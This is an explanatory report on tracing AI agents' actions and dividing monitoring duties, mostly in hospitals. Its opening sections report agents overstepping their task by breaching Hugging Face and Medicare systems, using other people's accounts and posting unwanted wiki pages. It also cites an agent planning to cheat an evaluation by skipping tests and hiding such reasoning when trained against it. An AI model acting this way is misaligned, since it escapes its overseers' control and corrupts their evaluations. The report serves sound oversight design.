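OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed its role within a day of making the connection. It treated the German wiki as misalignment, meaning model behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions, and did not announce it. Its leaders had known about the wiki for weeks when outside investigators found it, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web.

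The distinction has some basis. Hugging Face lost private data and had to repair its systems, while the wiki was nearly dead and nobody broke into the company behind it. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI also said neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. But the wiki's moderators still had unwanted pages to delete, whatever OpenAI called the incident. With a description of the posts, other website owners would have known what to look for.

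The label can also limit an investigation. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged the people investigating the Hugging Face breach from extending their work to other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Two people familiar with the investigation called it unusually compartmentalized. Secrecy may protect evidence and the privacy of those affected, but it also makes it harder for a team to recognize its own problem in another team's case.

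On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean toward openness "even when significance is uncertain". It now notifies an organization if a model bypassed the organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its services. The cases so far include agents that posted unwanted messages on websites. With a threshold this low, an organization may receive many notices about trivial events and be slower to open an important one.

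The Medicare breach led the Australian government to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review by its agencies, and it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

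The bill's reporting duty is much narrower. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article, explains that the duty covers only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss-of-control scenario, and only when they occur outside "structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it, even though the two representatives cited it as an example when they introduced the bill. The draft dates from July 13, before either company had said anything in public, so the drafters couldn't have foreseen this.

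### Making an agent's actions traceable

The incidents suggest several ways to make it easier to find out what an agent did and who should deal with it. None of the companies has published a trial comparing these measures, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

An agent should have its own account. If Eastmere's booking agent works through the secretary's account, cardiology will see 900 cancellations under the secretary's name, even if the secretary was not working at the time. With a separate account, an analyst could see at once from the log that software was responsible, and could list everything else the agent had changed.

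A separate account helps only while the agent uses it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents acted through accounts that belonged to other people, and thousands of recorded events did not show where they came from. Separate accounts therefore expose ordinary mistakes better than they expose an agent that has gone far beyond its task.

The account should also be linked to a named owner, who can be listed in an inventory. A scoring program may only need an owner who can be reached during office hours. An agent that runs on Friday night needs someone who can answer the phone then, or a schedule that keeps it idle when nobody can.

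Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give a person or program access to a system. If the booking agent's credentials had covered only surgical appointments, it could not have changed cardiology's calendar, whatever it concluded about duplicates. Narrow access also shortens an investigation, because there are fewer places to search. But agents are often useful because they can work across several systems. If every new permission takes weeks to arrange, a busy team may lend the agent a manager's account, which would be worse than giving it slightly too much access of its own.

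Someone also has to keep the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining an agent's chain of thought and its use of tools such as browsers and programming interfaces. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made it unusable by changing the system. A log stored only on that computer would have been hard to recover.

The records should therefore go to a separate system that the agent cannot change, which also protects them from repairs. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the crashed service in July, it cleared the message board without knowing how important the board was. OpenAI evidently had other records, because it could still quote what agents had written in May. A small organization that reinstalled a faulty server might have had nothing left to study.

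Organizations also have to keep logs long enough. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, so an organization that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of it by then. The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would have been enough in that case.

An agent's record of its reasoning may not show what it is really doing. In an example the same paper cites from Baker and colleagues, an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Other agents may write less revealing reasoning. Baker and colleagues also found that training a model hard against suspicious reasoning can make the reasoning look harmless while the behavior continues. A record of the agent's actions, such as which appointments it canceled, is less likely to mislead.

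Logs shorten an incident only if someone looks at them while it is happening. Since the breach, OpenAI has connected its monitors to alerts that page both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes sense when a mistaken pause does little harm. In a hospital, pausing an agent that orders medicines could also be dangerous, so Eastmere would need a safe way to carry on without it. OpenAI has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

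Paging two groups addresses the failure of late May, when one team saw the warning signs and another later handled the outage. Eastmere could similarly alert both the agent's owner and the department whose records are changing. A cardiology receptionist would recognize a sudden burst of cancellations as unusual, even without knowing anything about AI. But if every small change sets off an alert, staff will learn to ignore the alerts, as they did with Epic's sepsis score.

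Finally, outsiders need someone to contact. A program that visits websites can include its operator's name and email address with each request, which takes almost no effort. With that information, the moderators of the German wiki would have known in June whom to write to. Their message would have helped only if it had reached someone able to search the agents' logs, rather than a customer service desk. An agent that strays from its task may also omit or falsify its contact information, so website owners would still need another way to reach the large AI companies.

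Organizations that receive warnings also need to get them promptly to someone who can act. Services Australia had a suitable address, but nobody saw OpenAI's email on the day it arrived. At Eastmere, the first warning from outside would probably be a phone call from a patient asking why an appointment had disappeared. Someone who answers that call on Saturday could still save most of Monday's clinic if they know that the booking agent exists and have its owner's number.

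## Who is responsible for looking

An organization can list an owner for every AI tool and still have nobody checking whether the tools work. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) describes this situation in hospitals, where many professions help introduce an AI tool but often none of them is responsible for monitoring and maintaining it.

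### Failures found by chance

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people: ten clinical informaticists (who manage the data and software clinicians use), five experts in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Most could describe an AI model that had failed. In nearly every case, someone had discovered the failure by chance or through a one-off check.

One computer scientist had worked in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher said that the data made no sense. The laboratory system may not have used AI, but any sepsis score that depended on it would have received wrong inputs during that time.

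The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic medical center recalled that about five years earlier, nobody was monitoring anything. The center then decided to check its models once a year. With yearly checks, a fault that begins at a random time would continue for an average of six months before the next check.

When asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees tended to suggest someone else. A machine-learning researcher said it was not a researcher's role to make sure deployment went well, and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. Others also doubted that IT departments had time. A legal expert compared leaving the job to doctors with sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper.

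Owens and colleagues attribute the gap partly to strategic ignorance, the sociologist Linsey McGoey's term for ignorance that people maintain because it benefits them. A hospital that doesn't measure a tool's errors has no record of them for a patient's lawyer to find, and because it can claim it didn't know about the harm, it may escape liability. Interviewees also said people in the field knew about drift and bias but were afraid of being "left behind".

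The interviews don't establish the motive, though. A hospital may also fail to monitor its tools because it lacks staff or can't decide what to measure, and interviewees mentioned both problems. Offering hospitals free monitoring could help distinguish these explanations, since hospitals short of staff should accept it and those that would rather not know should find reasons to decline.

Twenty-one interviews can show that a problem exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Owens and colleagues found no example of structured, well-established monitoring. If one hospital in ten had it, even a random sample of 21 hospitals would have an 11% chance of including none of them (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). The actual sample was not random, because the researchers found people through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from earlier interviewees, who may have suggested colleagues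 with similar worries.

All the interviewees did some academic research, so they probably knew large, well-funded hospitals best. If monitoring is weak there, small rural hospitals are unlikely to do better.

### What hospitals report

A national survey gives a more favorable picture. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report, analyzes answers the American Hospital Association collected between April and September 2024. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, and 58% said they had done so for all or most.

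These percentages describe 1,587 hospitals with predictive models in their electronic health record or in an app linked to it. The survey's response rate was 51%. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct the results if well-organized hospitals were more likely to answer. If 79% of the hospitals that answered monitored a model and only 50% of the others did, the true figure would be about 65%.

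The wording of the survey question probably matters more. Hospitals reported what share of their models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check one month after launch would count. This may explain much of the difference between the survey and the interviews.

One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital. That person may not know what the radiology department does with its own models. Eighteen percent of respondents did not know what share of their hospital's models anyone had evaluated or monitored after launch, and only about 3% said "none". If the person who knows most about a hospital's IT doesn't know, the hospital probably has no central record of the checks.

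The figures also leave out generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it by 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The study doesn't cover monitoring, so it can't show whether the checks have kept up.

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Hospitals could choose several answers:

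| Accountable for evaluating models | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee or similar | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Of the hospitals, 74% chose more than one accountable party, and a quarter chose four. The answers don't show whether the parties shared responsibility for each model or divided the models between them. At Eastmere, the head of radiology might be accountable for the scan program and a committee for the sepsis score. The hospital would then report two accountable parties, although each tool had only one. The answers also don't show whether the department leaders knew they were accountable.

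### The problem of many hands

When several people contribute to a failure, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. He rejected two common solutions, holding the people at the top responsible and holding the whole group responsible. He preferred to ask whether each person's actions helped cause the result and whether that person acted voluntarily.

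In the lactate case at Eastmere, patients received falsely low sepsis scores, yet the laboratory staff and the vendor each have a reasonable excuse. The laboratory staff, who helped cause the failure, did not know that the score depended on the old code. The vendor chose how its program would handle missing values but did not know that Eastmere's would go missing.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the person could easily have found out. If Eastmere's inventory listed every tool's inputs, the laboratory staff could check which tools used lactate before changing the code. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson recommends an independent investigation of both individual actions and structural defects, after which the organization can designate specific people as overseers. At Eastmere, the investigation might find that nobody had to approve changes to laboratory codes,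 and an overseer could then make sure that such changes required approval.

### Leaving the check to someone else

Having many people involved makes it difficult to assign responsibility after a failure, and can also make it less likely that anyone looks for the failure. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a game in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit for the whole group, but everyone would prefer someone else to do it.

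Suppose *n* departments use the same sepsis score, and any of them can check it at a cost *c*, such as a week of an analyst's salary. If at least one department checks, the vendor fixes the fault for all of them. If none does, each suffers a loss *b*, which is larger than *c*.

The symmetric equilibrium is the case in which all departments behave in the same way and none can do better by changing only its own behavior. Let *q* be the chance that a given department doesn't check. A department that checks pays *c* for certain. A department that doesn't check loses *b* only if the other *n* − 1 departments don't check either, which has a probability of *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Departments will leave the choice to chance only if both options cost the same on average:

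c = b·q^(n − 1)

Solving for *q* gives (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The chance that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If checking costs a tenth of the loss, the results are:

| Departments | Chance that a given department checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 4 | 54% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |

In this model, if a check costs a tenth as much as the loss, adding departments makes it more likely that nobody checks, but the chance never exceeds 10%. The cost of checking can matter more than the number of departments. If a check costs half as much as the loss, the chance that none of four departments checks is about 40%.

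The model assumes that all departments have the same costs and losses, decide at the same time without talking, and care only about themselves. Real departments can talk to each other, which should help. The model also assumes that each department's own loss is larger than the cost of checking. But most of the harm falls on patients, and a selfish department will never check if the cost exceeds its own loss. Finally, the model assumes that one check protects everyone, but a check on one ward could miss a fault that affects only another.

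Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people were less likely to volunteer in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often than smaller ones, the opposite of the prediction.

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, offered online workers a second round of a job rating comments for hate speech. The whole team received a bonus if at least one member volunteered. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. At that rate, a team of three would have no volunteer about one time in ten, and a team of 30 would practically always have one.

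The workers did respond to the chance of a free ride, because 68% volunteered when the bonus depended only on their own work. In another experiment, the researchers told workers that volunteering mattered only for the money, and team size did make a difference. These results are encouraging because monitoring a sepsis score has an obvious purpose. However, every worker in the experiment was asked directly and knew how to do the job, while a department head may never have heard that the sepsis score needs checking.

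It also helps if one party can do the work more easily than the others. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), students played a game in which one player could steal from the rest, and any victim could recover the money for everyone by paying a fee. When all victims faced the same fee, each was less likely to pay it in groups of five than in groups of two. When one victim's fee was 25 units and the others' was 35, the groups tended to leave the job to the victim with the lower fee. At first, that victim was less likely to pay in the larger groups, but the difference disappeared as the game went on.

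At Eastmere, the central data team might be able to check the sepsis score with the least effort. But the other departments would have to know this, and the data team would have to know that those departments were relying on it. Naming the data team as the tool's owner makes both clear.

### Layers with different duties

An organization can also make several parties accountable as a deliberate safeguard. Chang and colleagues compare the hospitals' answers with the three lines model used in financial services. In that model, the front-line unit manages the risks of its own work, a separate risk function sets standards and challenges the unit, and internal auditors test whether the other two are doing their jobs.

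The emergency department could compare Eastmere's sepsis scores with patients' outcomes every month. The risk office would decide how many missed cases were too many and contact any department that sent no figures. Once a year, an auditor would recalculate the miss rate in a few departments directly from patient records. Because each would have a different task, none could skip its own on the grounds that another had already done it.

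If each of the three lines independently missed a fault three times in ten, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But independence is hard to achieve. If the risk office and the auditors rely on figures from the emergency department, an error in those figures can mislead all three, and the chance that they all miss the fault may be close to 30%. People may also check less carefully if they know someone else will check after them.

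The survey can't show how many hospitals have layers of this kind. Its list of accountable parties didn't include internal audit, and a hospital that chose four parties might have all four doing the same job. A hospital can check by asking each party which task would go undone if it stopped. If none can name one, the extra parties probably add little protection.

### Answerable for a tool, blamed for an error

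A tool's owner is answerable for it and has to know how well it performs, explain the results and get problems fixed. That doesn't necessarily make the owner to blame for an error. The owner of Eastmere's sepsis score did not cause the lactate problem and would not deserve blame for it, but might deserve blame for ignoring a chart that showed every lactate value was missing.

Owners have a reason not to look for faults if the organization blames them for every fault they find. Suppose a fault that nobody looks for comes to light one time in ten. A purely selfish owner would look only if the penalty for a late discovery were more than ten times the penalty for reporting the fault early, even before counting the work involved. Most owners also care about patients, so few would reason this way, but the less noticeable a fault is, the less an owner risks by leaving it alone.

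Eastmere could reduce this problem by promising not to punish owners for faults they find and report, while still holding them accountable for checks they fail to do.

Fear of blame also discourages incident reports. The person who notices a wrong score may already have acted on it, so reporting the program can mean admitting their own mistake. Suppose four nurses see the same fault, and each would lose a tenth as much by reporting it as they would if nobody did. Diekmann's formula gives a 4.6% chance that none of them reports it. If fear of blame raises that fraction to four-tenths, the chance rises to 29%.

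Committees can make blame easier to bear. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues that if a well-chosen team made a wrong decision, its members could "all share the blame together". Sharing blame may make people more willing to admit mistakes, but may also leave nobody with a clear duty to correct them. For each tool, a committee could make one person responsible for bringing the latest results to its next meeting.

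An informaticist told Owens and colleagues that a certified US hospital laboratory must appoint a director, who can delegate tasks but remains the single point of contact. The laboratory must also evaluate tests locally, even if the FDA has approved them. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper, proposes a similar role for AI, a chief health AI officer who would vet tools and continuously monitor their performance.

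Assigning such duties to a post is safer than assigning them to a particular person. Another informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better jobs. If the duty belongs to the post, the next person in that post will at least know that the tool needs checking.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can easily fall on the last person who used the tool, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

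The doctor signed the discharge letter that left out a patient's blood thinner, but nothing in the letter shows that the vendor had updated the program or that Eastmere had not tested the new version. An investigator who sees only the letter will probably blame the doctor.

Whether the blame is fair depends largely on whether the person could have found the error. The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* could have looked up their citations and had a professional duty to do so. A doctor could notice the missing drug by comparing the letter with the patient's medication list, but this is less realistic if the hospital allows one minute per letter. A nurse looking at a falsely low sepsis score can't see that the program has filled in a normal lactate value.

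Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs made users of their chat tools responsible for checking the output. There is a case for this, because a doctor who knows the patient can catch errors that no central office would recognize. But in the experiment with drafted replies to patients, doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. An organization that depends on this check should test how well it works, for example by asking doctors to review practice letters with planted errors. If they miss half the errors, the organization can't reasonably blame each miss in real use on one doctor's carelessness.

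### What vendors and hospitals owe each other

A vendor and a hospital each need information from the other to monitor the tool well. The vendor knows when its program changes and may hear about faults from other customers, while the hospital knows what happened to its patients and when its own data or procedures changed.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests that vendors may supply technical documentation and updates, while the hospital remains responsible for approving and overseeing the tool. The hospital should also keep its own record of the version in use. An analyst can then see whether errors increased after an update, even one the vendor called minor.

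The hospital has to keep repeating this check. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, which deals with software that drafts notes from conversations, calls for continuous monitoring by the hospital because vendors update their prompts, settings and underlying models, and clinicians change how they use the software.

It makes sense for the hospital to compare predictions with outcomes, because the vendor usually can't see the outcomes. Leaving all testing of updates to customers makes less sense, because 200 hospitals that receive the same faulty update would each have to find the fault separately, and some have few people to do it. In the 2024 survey, 38% of independent hospitals had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 62% of hospitals in a larger system.

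A contract for Eastmere's sepsis score might divide the work like this:

| | Vendor | Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Tests each version and announces it in advance | Records the version and checks it on local patients |
| Inputs | Lists them and sends an alert if one disappears | Tells the vendor before changing a data source |
| Accuracy | Supplies the original inputs and scores | Compares the scores with outcomes |
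| Faults | Investigates and warns other customers | Reports them and stops using the score if necessary |

Some failures come from a combination of causes. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) note in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that it is hard to tell who is accountable when harm results from interactions between a model's design, its local setup and the way clinicians use it. The lactate problem is one such failure, and a contract that made each side responsible only for its own mistakes might not cover it. An automatic alert to both sides when lactate values disappear would be more useful, because it would work even if the laboratory staff had never heard of the sepsis score.

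Eastmere also needs enough access to carry out its duties, so the contract should require the vendor to store the original inputs, including any gaps, and to keep the scores long enough for small departments to use them.

Contracts are harder to manage when each department buys its own AI tools. If twenty departments sign separate contracts, the vendors' notices go to twenty people, some of whom may have left. Models built in-house have no vendor, and free chatbots usually have standard terms that a doctor can't negotiate. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from their health record vendor, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had models developed in-house. These groups overlap, so many hospitals need several arrangements. Departments could still choose their own tools if the central IT office supplied standard contract terms and a single address for notices.

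A contract can also cover near misses that the law does not require hospitals to report, such as an urgent scan that a radiologist happens to find at the bottom of the queue. It could require Eastmere to report these to the vendor, and the vendor to tell other customers who could have the same problem.

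## Ways of dividing the monitoring work, and how a warning reaches other teams

Even with a good vendor contract, Eastmere must still decide which of its own people check the results. Each team can monitor its own tools, or a central committee can approve and monitor all of them. Alternatively, a central unit can supply methods and pooled data while named local owners act on the results. Independent reviewers can also investigate from outside. These arrangements differ in how well they catch visible breakdowns, wrong answers in single cases and silent failures.

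### Each team on its own

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, started with a separate workgroup for each AI tool, as Liao, Adelaine and colleagues describe in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022). In each group, doctors, nurses, data scientists and IT staff tested the tool on local patients, examined its inputs, and tracked its accuracy and use after launch.

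In this arrangement, the results stay with the team. That works well for visible breakdowns and for many wrong answers in single cases, because the people who see the problem know both the patients and the tool. It works badly for silent failures, since one department may need most of a year to collect enough cases to detect one. Other teams may also never hear what one team has learned, so if Eastmere's surgical department discovers that the letter program leaves out blood thinners, cardiology may keep using it.

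The cost is easy to overlook because it is spread over many budgets. IHI describes organizations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. If Eastmere's twenty departments had two tools each, they would have 120 of these roles to fill. One person can take on several, but many departments have no data scientist.

Liao and colleagues valued the workgroups' expertise and speed. But after several tools had gone live, nobody could see all of them, and UW Health needed more consistent oversight.

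### A central committee

UW Health then created a committee that vets every clinical AI tool before launch and keeps track of those in use. For each tool, the committee sets up a subcommittee, which tests the tool in detail and keeps meeting after launch to check its performance. By August 2022, the program had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications.

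These results are better evidence that the committee can manage tools than that it can catch failures. UW Health retired both tools because it no longer needed them. One predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor, but it became pointless once patient numbers grew and the hospital scheduled more doctors every day. The sub-committees also replaced some models with better versions, so they were evidently measuring performance. But the published results don't include any tool that UW Health withdrew because it had begun to fail.

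A committee can oversee only the tools it knows about. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may miss AI inside a broader product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm. Their committee also excludes models with no clear connection to patient care and some FDA-approved software that the hospital can't modify. A similar committee at Eastmere would not cover the billing model and might not cover the radiology program.

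*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, describes a committee at another health system, Bryan Health. Five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality, and data, have each written 12 questions about proposed tools. A central workgroup decides which tools need all five reviews and combines the answers into one risk profile. In March 2026, Bryan Health was still working out how to monitor tools after launch.

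An approval review can keep out a tool that was never suited to the hospital, which later monitoring cannot do. But a committee that meets once a month will not see a wrong answer on a ward, and it will see a silent failure only if someone has prepared figures that would show it. The main drawbacks are the time the review takes from members and the delay before a team can start using the tool.

### Central methods and local owners

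At Duke Health in North Carolina, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Staff report safety problems through the reporting system they already use, which now includes a flag for AI. When a report is flagged, the two owners, a central monitor and a clinical reviewer from the AI program join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the severity and cause, and the owners fix the problem. Other concerns, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day, go on a separate central list.

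Duke also built dashboards that show problems by tool, location and severity. Duke normalizes the counts to make them comparable, but Joyce and colleagues don't specify how. If it divides the counts by the number of uses, wider use alone wouldn't raise them, whereas it might have raised the number of TruDi reports.

This arrangement should handle wrong answers in single cases well, because someone sees the reports from every ward. Silent failures are harder to catch because the dashboards count only problems that somebody noticed. If the sepsis score begins to miss twice as many patients and nobody suspects it, the count will not change. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI. The central unit also needs predictions and outcomes from every department, including those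 with no complaints.

The American College of Radiology has a registry that automatically collects outcome data from certain AI tools at many organizations and sends each participating organization its own results. Because the college has more data than a single hospital, it can identify a trend sooner.

A central unit needs analysts and connections to each department's data, and the local owners need time to respond, but the analysts only have to write each analysis once. Joyce and colleagues don't report how many faults Duke's system has found or how quickly, and Economou works for the Duke program that the paper describes. Duke has therefore described its design in detail but provided little evidence yet of how well it works.

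### Independent review in banks

People who chose or approved a tool may be reluctant to find fault with it. Banks have the most developed answer to this problem. They use models to make lending decisions and estimate losses, and US regulators have had detailed guidance on the risks since 2011. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

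The guidance recommends "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find flaws, independence to stay objective and influence to get changes made. At a hospital, such a reviewer might have asked why Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Internal auditors do the same job as in the three lines model and generally don't repeat these reviews.

Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models. Their regulators also want them to validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

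The guidance does not require a separate department for this work. The regulators say a review's quality depends on its rigor, not on how the bank organizes its risk staff. Joyce and colleagues similarly recommend a governance team for hospitals that, if possible, shares no members with the team deploying the tool.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that regulators will not criticize a bank simply for departing from the new guidance. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

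The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November framework for bank examiners, fills part of this gap. The title is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order. The framework covers accountable owners, inventories, suspension and recovery, but a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), points out that it creates no requirements for banks.

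The OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the possible consequences of a failure, not to how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By this standard, Eastmere's booking agent needs closer supervision than a much more advanced program that summarizes meetings.

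Guidance shows what regulators want, but it doesn't show how well banks do it or how many failures they prevent. The closest hospital example in practice is the inspector general's review of chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It found gaps the department's leaders had left open, but the full report took eight months. Independent reviewers are good at finding flaws in a tool or in how a team measures it, but they are too slow to catch most wrong answers while those answers still matter. They are also expensive for a small organization, because they need specialist skills and don't run any tools themselves.

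### The case for central and for local control

| Arrangement | Where information goes | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team alone | Stays in the team | Visible breakdowns and wrong answers in single cases | Silent failures | The same work repeated in every team |
| Central committee | Proposals and summaries go to the committee | Tools that are unsuitable from the start | Wrong answers in single cases, and silent failures between reviews | Members' time and delayed launches |
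| Central unit with local owners | Reports and data go to the unit, and results go back to the owners | All three kinds of failure, if the unit has outcome data | Small declines in one department | Analysts, data connections and owners' time |
| Independent reviewers | Methods and original data go to the reviewers on request | Silent failures, including those that a team's own measurements hide | Failures that start and end between reviews | Specialists who run no tools |

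All four will miss tools that nobody has listed, apart from those a team monitors for itself.

Supporters of central control can point to the speed of pooled checks and to the independence of people who did not choose the tool.

The main arguments for local control are context, speed and less bureaucracy. Staff on the cancer ward know that their patients set off the sepsis alert all day, while a central analyst might see only that staff ignore warnings. Local staff can also stop using a bad tool within minutes. A central body may be excessive for an organization with few tools, and Liao and colleagues doubt that they could have justified their committee before several tools were in use. Strict central control could also lead more teams to adopt tools without telling the IT office.

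Which side is right depends partly on how many faults affect every department and how many affect only one. An organization could get some idea of this by sorting its past faults into those two groups. It can also divide the decisions. For example, central staff could define what counts as a serious error, so that counts are comparable across wards, while each ward decides when to stop using a tool.

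Very little research compares the arrangements. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence on clinical AI after development, drawn from four databases. Of 628 records screened, 18 studies were included, and only a few of those monitored tools in live use. Those few came from high-income countries, mostly from radiology and other technically advanced services. The review found no prospective trials of monitoring and no proof that one way of organizing it leads to better outcomes than another.

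Hospitals may have useful results that they never published in a journal, and the review did not search systematically for such results. For now, the judgments in the table are based on reasoning and a few examples.

### What an audit costs

Stanford needed 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months to audit two models for reliability and fairness, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. The models, one from Epic and one from Stanford, identify patients who should talk with their doctors about their wishes for future care.

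*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one or two years, so that they did not have to wait to see which patients died. They announced the request at meetings and by email, and thanked doctors with bags of chocolates. Doctors in primary care, cancer care and general hospital medicine returned 982 answers. One of them sometimes looked at the Stanford model's result before answering, which biased the comparison in that model's favor.

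The audit found that in primary care, Epic's model flagged only 25 of the 68 patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors. But some groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity had fewer than ten patients, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the models performed fairly for those groups. Data from other hospitals might have helped where more analysis of the same patients would not.

At roughly 58 hours per model, auditing 40 tools once a year would take about 2,300 hours, a little more than one full-time job. A large hospital group could afford that. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in use. That seems too pessimistic given what Stanford did, but Stanford is unusually well equipped, and an audit that takes eight months is too slow to serve as an alarm. Continuous monitoring would cost extra. Nigam Shah,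 chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by a hypothetical 20%.

IHI reports that most organizations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most health systems don't have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively. It recommends putting more effort into monitoring a model that affects the treatment of very sick patients than one that helps schedule appointments. That makes sense for most scheduling tools, but not for Eastmere's booking agent. IHI also suggests that every organization have at least a schedule for checks, a list of figures to report, and limits that trigger a formal review of whether to keep the tool.

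### When many teams share one model

A vendor's mistake reaches every department that uses its program, often on the same day. Departments could limit the spread by buying different programs, but a shared failure is easier to recognize. If errors rise in twenty departments in the week of an update, the update is an obvious possible cause. A rise in only one department could be due to the program, a new doctor or chance.

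Suppose each letter-writing program has a 10% chance per year of a bad update that doubles its error rate. If twenty departments each use a different program, an average of two departments a year would get a bad update, and each would take about ten months to detect it, for a total of about 20 department-months of faulty letters. If all twenty share one program, there is a 10% chance each year that they all get a bad update, so the average is still two departments a year. But the departments would detect it in about two weeks by pooling their checks, which reduces the average to about one department-month.

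The advantage disappears if nobody pools the data. Each department would again need about ten months to notice the fault, and all twenty would have it at the same time. Even with pooling, a shared failure can strain the backup, since a pharmacist who could check one department's letters by hand for a week couldn't do it for twenty.

Different products can also fail together. The regulators' guidance for banks recommends assessing the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. At Eastmere, the new laboratory code might disrupt the sepsis score, a kidney warning and a model that predicts intensive care admissions, even though they come from three different vendors. Staff could find the connection in the inventory only if it recorded each tool's data sources.

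### Warning the other teams

When the surgical department finds that the letter program leaves out blood thinners, someone first has to find out who else runs the same version. Joyce and colleagues report that many health systems already have an inventory that lists model versions and owners. But the version number may not be enough. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a proposal for hospital documentation, recommends also tracking changes to prompts, templates and thresholds, because each can alter a tool's behavior. Surgery and cardiology may run the same version with different templates, and only one template may cause the program to leave out the drug.

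The warning can be short. It should name the product and version, describe the error, tell staff what to do in the meantime, identify the past cases that need checking and give a contact. Eastmere shouldn't wait to learn the cause before sending it. The FDA took 17 months to warn the public about contaminated duodenoscopes, but an internal message marked "suspected" can go out the same afternoon, and Eastmere can correct it later if the suspicion is wrong. Someone in the central unit should review each warning before it goes out, to reduce false alarms.

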